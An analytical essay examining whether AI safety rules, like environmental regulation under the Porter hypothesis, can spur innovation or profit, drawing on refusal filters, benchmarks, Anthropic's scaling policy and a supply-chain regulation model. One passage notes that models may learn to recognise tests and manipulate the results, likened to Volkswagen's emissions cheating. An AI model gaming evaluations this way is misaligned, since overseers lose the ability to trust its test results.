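The weak version is that pressure for safety leads developers to find better safety methods. Anthropic's filters are a plausible example, since Claude Fable 5.1 blocks fewer requests by mistake than Fable 5 did at launch, though its filters are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. A more accurate filter, like a cheaper scrubber, reduces the burden of protection but can't by itself turn that burden into a net benefit.

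To test the weak version, a researcher could compare developers under new pressure with similar ones who aren't, and measure how much harm their methods prevent for each legitimate request they block. Counting safety papers, as economists count green patents, would be a poor substitute. Ren and colleagues point out that public pressure and grants give researchers a reason to describe capability work as safety work, so the count could rise without any new safety methods.

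According to the narrow version, developers innovate more when a rule sets a safety target than when it prescribes a method. A prescribed method may also work badly. The taxonomy of agent benchmarks reports that adding safety instructions to the prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5–10%. A rule requiring such instructions would not reward developers for finding something better.

But a target works only if someone can measure it, and AI safety has no standard unit like a ton of sulphur dioxide. On R-Judge, a model that calls every record unsafe gets a headline score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored. A developer could therefore meet a target of 0.69 with a model that cannot tell safe records from unsafe ones. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81%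 covered only risks that researchers already knew about, and that 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates, which ignore how serious a failure is.

Yu and colleagues suggest weighting each failure rate by how often people make that kind of request:

share of all requests that get an unsafe answer = (1 − refusal rate) × share of requests of that kind

Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm, which made up 0.05% of a sample of real conversations, and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which made up 5.93%. By the formula, about 0.001% of all requests would get an unsafe answer about self-harm, and 0.9% would get one involving sexual content. The paper's figure of 0.12% for sexual content doesn't follow from its own formula. A rule that required an 80% refusal rate in each category would pass both, although users would get unsafe answers involving sexual content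 about 800 times as often as unsafe answers about self-harm. The weighting still leaves out severity, and a single bad answer about self-harm may do far more damage.

*Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), an interview study, found that people who develop safety benchmarks often don't know whether anyone uses them, and that some doubt how meaningful they are. Good evidence for the narrow version would have to compare similar developers under both kinds of rule, using a measure of harm they couldn't easily game.

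In the strong version of the claim, developers end up more capable or more competitive than they would have been without the pressure. Evidence for it would have to count the whole cost, including filters, delays and whatever the safety staff would otherwise have built. Mythos Preview was both the best-aligned and the most capable model its maker had released, but that isn't enough, because the company might have built a more capable one with the same money.

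It also matters whether the claim is about capability or competitiveness. If a safety technique improves every developer's models by 10%, they all become more capable, but none gains an advantage over the others. RLHF is the best candidate for such a technique, since alignment researchers helped develop it and the whole industry now uses it. But if product teams would have found the same method a year later, safety research deserves credit only for the benefits of having it a year earlier.

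## Where the analogy with regulation holds and where it fails

Porter and van der Linde wrote about factories that a government had ordered to pollute less. An AI developer that trains its model to refuse dangerous requests differs from these factories in who makes the rule, how fast the product changes and how easily customers can leave. Some of these differences make factories a poor guide to AI, but others matter less than they seem to.

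### Who imposes the measure

Most safety training is voluntary. A developer would do some of it anyway to make a good product, and can skip any measure it expects to lose money on. So if voluntary safety training turns out to be profitable, that is weak evidence that compulsory measures would be too.

A rule that a company sets for itself is the nearest thing to an outside rule. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required certain safeguards before its models reached certain levels of capability. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's 2026 rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy made Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak (trick into giving dangerous help). Researchers prioritised the Constitutional Classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy. His account supports the weak version of the Porter hypothesis, though he helped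 to invent such policies and isn't a neutral witness. It doesn't support the strong version, since he is "pretty uncertain" that the result was worth the effort.

Anthropic's experience also gives the narrow version some support. An early version of the policy called for new evaluations after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), this led teams to test often rather than thoroughly, so the company changed the interval to six months. Karnofsky worries that the policy's security standard had a similar effect, drawing staff towards preventing the theft of model weights and away from less glamorous security work. This is what we would expect if prescriptive rules misdirect effort, though the evidence is one company's recollections rather than a controlled comparison.

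### Gains that a racing developer might miss

The strong version of the Porter hypothesis usually requires firms to overlook profitable improvements, and Palmer and colleagues doubted that they do. AI developers seem unlikely to overlook the obvious ones, since they test their models constantly and their customers can switch to a rival within minutes. Developers adopted RLHF without any law requiring it.

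A company in a hurry can still fail to coordinate its work. Karnofsky describes how many parts of Anthropic had to cooperate to make jailbreaks harder. Engineers had to build filters into production systems, other staff handle complaints about false alarms, and outside partners run the same filters. These groups had different managers and priorities, and without a formal requirement some would probably have done the work and others not. This resembles the economic models in which managers' interests differ from the firm's. But the work was meant to improve safety, and Karnofsky doesn't claim that it raised profits.

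A rule seems most likely to pay for itself when it prevents accidents, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, because developers can easily neglect that benefit. A rule that only makes models refuse more is much less likely to uncover a profit that developers had missed.

### Years to pay back, months between models

In Quebec's factories, the gains from regulation appeared in the third and fourth years. An AI developer may have replaced its model several times by then. Suppose it spends €12 million on safety data that saves €2 million on each later model, and it releases three models a year. The developer recovers the €12 million after six models, or two years, if the data stays useful that long. If the data becomes useless after three models, the developer recovers only half.

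Whether safety training yields a return therefore depends on how much of the work carries over from one model to the next. OpenAI cut the time for its alignment work from nine months to three by reusing data and code, so a return is still possible even when models are replaced quickly.

The speed of AI development makes it harder to collect evidence about risks. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial to test whether its models could help people make biological weapons. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish, so a regulator who waited for conclusive results would always be writing rules for old models.

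### Metering a chimney and testing a model

The United States could cap sulphur dioxide because power stations can measure it in tons, but nobody can measure alignment that way. Anthropic also had trouble measuring the biological risk from its models. They passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that the risk was high.

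Models may also become able to recognise a test and manipulate the result, as the current version of Anthropic's policy acknowledges. A chimney can't recognise an emissions test, although Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official tests and reduce their emissions during them.

A power station's emissions can be measured against a cap, however it chooses to reduce them. AI safety has no equivalent measure, so it is hard to write a rule that is both flexible and binding. For future models, Anthropic has mostly replaced its lists of required controls with a recommendation that developers make "a strong argument" for safety. This leaves the method to the developer, as Porter and van der Linde wanted, but Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

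### Losses that never reach the accounts

The analogy works best for harm to outsiders. Much of the damage from a dangerous model would fall on people who neither made nor bought it, as a factory's soot does. The main difference is that the worst AI accidents would be rare and enormous.

Suppose a measure costs a developer $200 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents $1 billion of expected harm, so society gains $800 million. But a developer worth $100 billion can't lose more than that. The measure reduces its expected losses by at most $100 million, which leaves it at least $100 million worse off.

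This doesn't justify every safety measure. If the same measure lowered the chance by only 0.01 percentage points, it would prevent $100 million of expected harm and be a loss to society too. Such probabilities are harder to estimate than the harm from soot, because doctors can count the patients soot makes ill and there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

### Pollution havens

A country that tightens its pollution rules may send the pollution elsewhere. Economists separate two versions of this worry. Cherniwchan, Copeland and Taylor, in *Environmental Regulations and International Competitiveness*, define the pollution haven effect as stricter rules raising costs and reducing competitiveness for firms that export or compete with imports. The pollution haven hypothesis goes further and predicts that freer trade will move dirty industries to countries with weak rules. The effect can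 exist even if the hypothesis is false, because wages, skills and transport also influence where factories go.

The evidence mostly suggests that environmental regulation has a real but small effect on competitiveness. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, found that environmental rules can reduce trade, employment and productivity in the short run and affect where firms build plants. The losses occur mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, and are small compared with general trends in production. The OECD's *Global value chains, environmental policies, and the Pollution Haven hypothesis* reports that a widening gap in strictness between trading partners doesn't change their overall trade, but that the stricter country specialises somewhat more in clean industries and less in dirty ones.

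A regulation can have a small average effect and still do serious harm in some places. After the United States tightened its limit on airborne lead in 2009, far more used batteries went to Mexico for recycling, and more babies near the Mexican recycling plants were born underweight.

### Havens for AI users and developers

We should expect safety measures to drive away users more easily than pollution rules drive away factories, because moving a steelworks takes years, while a person whose request a chatbot refuses can try another one immediately. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the most extreme havens from safety rules, because a government can't recall the copies. A better model loses fewer users, since many will put up with some refusals to get better answers.

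This protection weakens as rivals catch up. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Abiri argues that a lead this short isn't worth giving up safety for. But the same figures suggest that a developer that slows down alone will soon lose its lead.

AI developers may find it harder than factory owners to escape regulation by moving abroad, though OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will send AI development to places with little oversight. A factory that moves abroad no longer has to meet its old country's pollution limit, even if it keeps selling to the same customers. The EU's AI Act, however, applies to systems sold in the EU wherever their developers are based, so a company would have to give up European customers to avoid it.

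China isn't an obvious refuge either. Abiri notes that the country has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and that Baidu held back its ERNIE Bot for about six months during a mandatory security assessment. Users who switch are probably a bigger problem for AI safety rules than companies that move.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

Rules can also shift work between companies in the same supply chain. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a client such as a hospital or law firm. First, a regulator can set a minimum level of safety for one or both firms. The developer then invests in performance and safety, the specialist adds to both, and the two firms share the revenue.

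In the paper's simplest example, the firms split the revenue equally, customers value safety as much as performance, and improving one doesn't change the cost of improving the other. Then

a firm's payoff from safety = ½ × final safety − (the firm's own safety investment)²

The table applies this formula to several rules. The amounts are in the model's own units, not real money.

| Rule | Developer invests | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
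| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist must reach 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| Developer must reach 0.3, specialist 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A minimum of 0.4 for the specialist makes the product less safe than the 0.5 the firms reach without a rule. It guarantees that the specialist will deliver 0.4 whatever the developer does, so the developer stops investing in safety. In this example, a rule for the specialist alone has this effect if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5. A higher minimum raises safety but leaves the specialist with most of the cost. The specialist stays in business because it also earns 0.19 from performance.

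A rule that sets minimums for both firms can make both better off. Without a rule, each firm pays the full cost of its own investment but gets only half the revenue from it, so both invest too little. They could promise each other to invest more, but the specialist would gain by cutting back at the end, and the developer knows this. A rule makes the promise credible, but if the minimums exceed 0.75 for the developer and 1.5 for the specialist, both firms are worse off than with no rule.

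Laufer and colleagues prove that both results hold for a range of cost functions. In their simulations, letting the firms renegotiate how they split the revenue didn't prevent the backfiring. A rule that applies only to the developer never backfires in the model.

Regulation can raise profits this way without any innovation or overlooked savings, but only because customers pay for safety. If they paid nothing for it, every minimum safety standard would be a pure cost to the firms. The model also has a single developer, so customers can't leave for a less careful one. Laufer and colleagues leave competition to future research, and it could well remove much of the gain.

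### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Competition was central to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause. An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

Anthropic gave three reasons why the old policy had become hard to sustain: its capability thresholds were too ambiguous to convince others that a danger had arrived, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. On the last point, it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the highest level of security against theft by states "currently not possible". Anthropic had, however, put its existing safeguards in place at "reasonable costs".

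GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger burdensome duties or a pause. GovAI describes the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards, and an escape clause let it lower them if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

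Under Anthropic's current policy, if the company has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them. It would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. These promises work somewhat like a minimum standard for the whole industry, but nobody enforces them, and Anthropic may not know what its rivals are doing.

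Critics mainly object that people had relied on the old promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that breaking that promise will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another, and will leave other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Habryka considers the old policy "obviously unworkable" and agrees with abandoning it, but thinks Anthropic should be held accountable for breaking the promise.

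GovAI also fears that other companies will copy the retreat, although it prefers an honest change to a promise Anthropic wouldn't have kept. It argues that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Karnofsky, speaking for himself, doesn't think the race to powerful AI is a coordination problem. He thinks a unilateral pause would probably look like a false alarm while the evidence of danger remains unclear.

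The decision shows that the fear of falling behind can weaken a commitment before any customer leaves. Anthropic fears that if it stops, less careful developers will overtake it, but it acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". OpenAI's pauses later that year show that a leading developer can stop some of its work for a week or two without disaster. They are much weaker evidence about the pause that Karnofsky expected the old policy to require, which might have lasted years.

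### Does the Porter hypothesis refute the "Regulation Sacrifice"?

Abiri uses the Porter hypothesis to attack what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He writes that a meta-analysis of 58 studies confirms that environmental rules "consistently drive innovation rather than suppress it". The footnote cites Cohen and Tubb, but their meta-analysis covers 103 publications. Its most likely result is a statistically insignificant effect on productivity or competitiveness. The number 58 matches the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which measured green innovation, not profit.

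Neither study supports Abiri's conclusion. He states the hypothesis in its strong form, in which innovation "more than offsets compliance costs", and treats it as proof that there is no sacrifice. Zhang and colleagues' results support the weak version and, in their view, the narrow one, but don't show whether innovation offsets the cost of compliance. Abiri also cites Dechezleprêtre and Sato's findings that rules have small effects on competitiveness and encourage clean innovation, but he omits their conclusion that the benefits of this innovation don't appear to outweigh the costs for the regulated firms.

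Several of Abiri's other examples use the wrong baseline. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after a series of reforms. In Britain, a scheme that let financial firms test products under supervision cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. Both cases show that a fast regulator is better for firms than a slow one, but neither compares regulation with no regulation. Abiri also presents a survey of investors as early evidence about AI regulation, although the survey was about digital assets.

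California's electric-car mandate is a better example, because it probably did help Tesla to grow. But Tesla had no petrol models to replace, so its success isn't evidence that the rule paid for itself at companies that did. IBM's experience fits the idea of overlooked savings more closely. The company reports that new standards for tracking where data comes from cut by about 60% the time it needed to clear data for use. However, these were cross-industry standards, not a legal requirement, so they don't show that firms need a law to find such savings.

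Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, also argue that regulation enables innovation. But they count only responsible innovation as innovation, so when a rule blocks a harmful product, they don't see it as a loss of innovation. Their best example is aviation, where the risk of a fatal crash fell from 1 in 25,000 departures in 1959 to 1 in 29 million. Strict rules clearly didn't prevent flying from becoming safe and popular. Better engines and navigation also made it safer, though, and the figures don't show whether the rules' benefits exceeded their costs.

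Abiri's argument against racing doesn't depend on the Porter hypothesis. If leads last only months and dangerous capabilities spread quickly, deregulation may be a bad bargain even if safety rules slow companies down.

### The case that AI rules slow innovation

Economists who expect AI rules to slow innovation have some strong evidence. After the GDPR took effect, the number of new apps in Google's store fell by half. Nobody can list the good products that were never made, so a government can easily overlook this loss. A delay can also be harmful when models improve every few months, and Baidu's six months would have been a long time in this market.

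Fixed costs are another concern because a small company has less revenue to cover them. Abiri himself cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. It raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Ninety percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and some stopped offering certain mortgages. A similar AI law could protect the largest developers from new competitors, even if those developers complained about it.

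The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, replies that Europe's technology companies lag behind America's mainly because of shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration and inflexible labour markets. These factors may well explain why Europe has so few giant companies, but not why the number of new apps fell so sharply just after one law took effect.

The GDPR may still be a poor guide to rules for the most powerful models. It restricted the use of personal data, which many apps depended on, and it applied to tiny firms as well as large ones. A law requiring testing and documentation for leading models could exempt small developers, and complying would probably cost well under 1% of what a developer invests in such a model. That law shouldn't slow innovation much, but one that required approval before every release could slow it considerably, especially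 if the regulator had too few staff to keep up.
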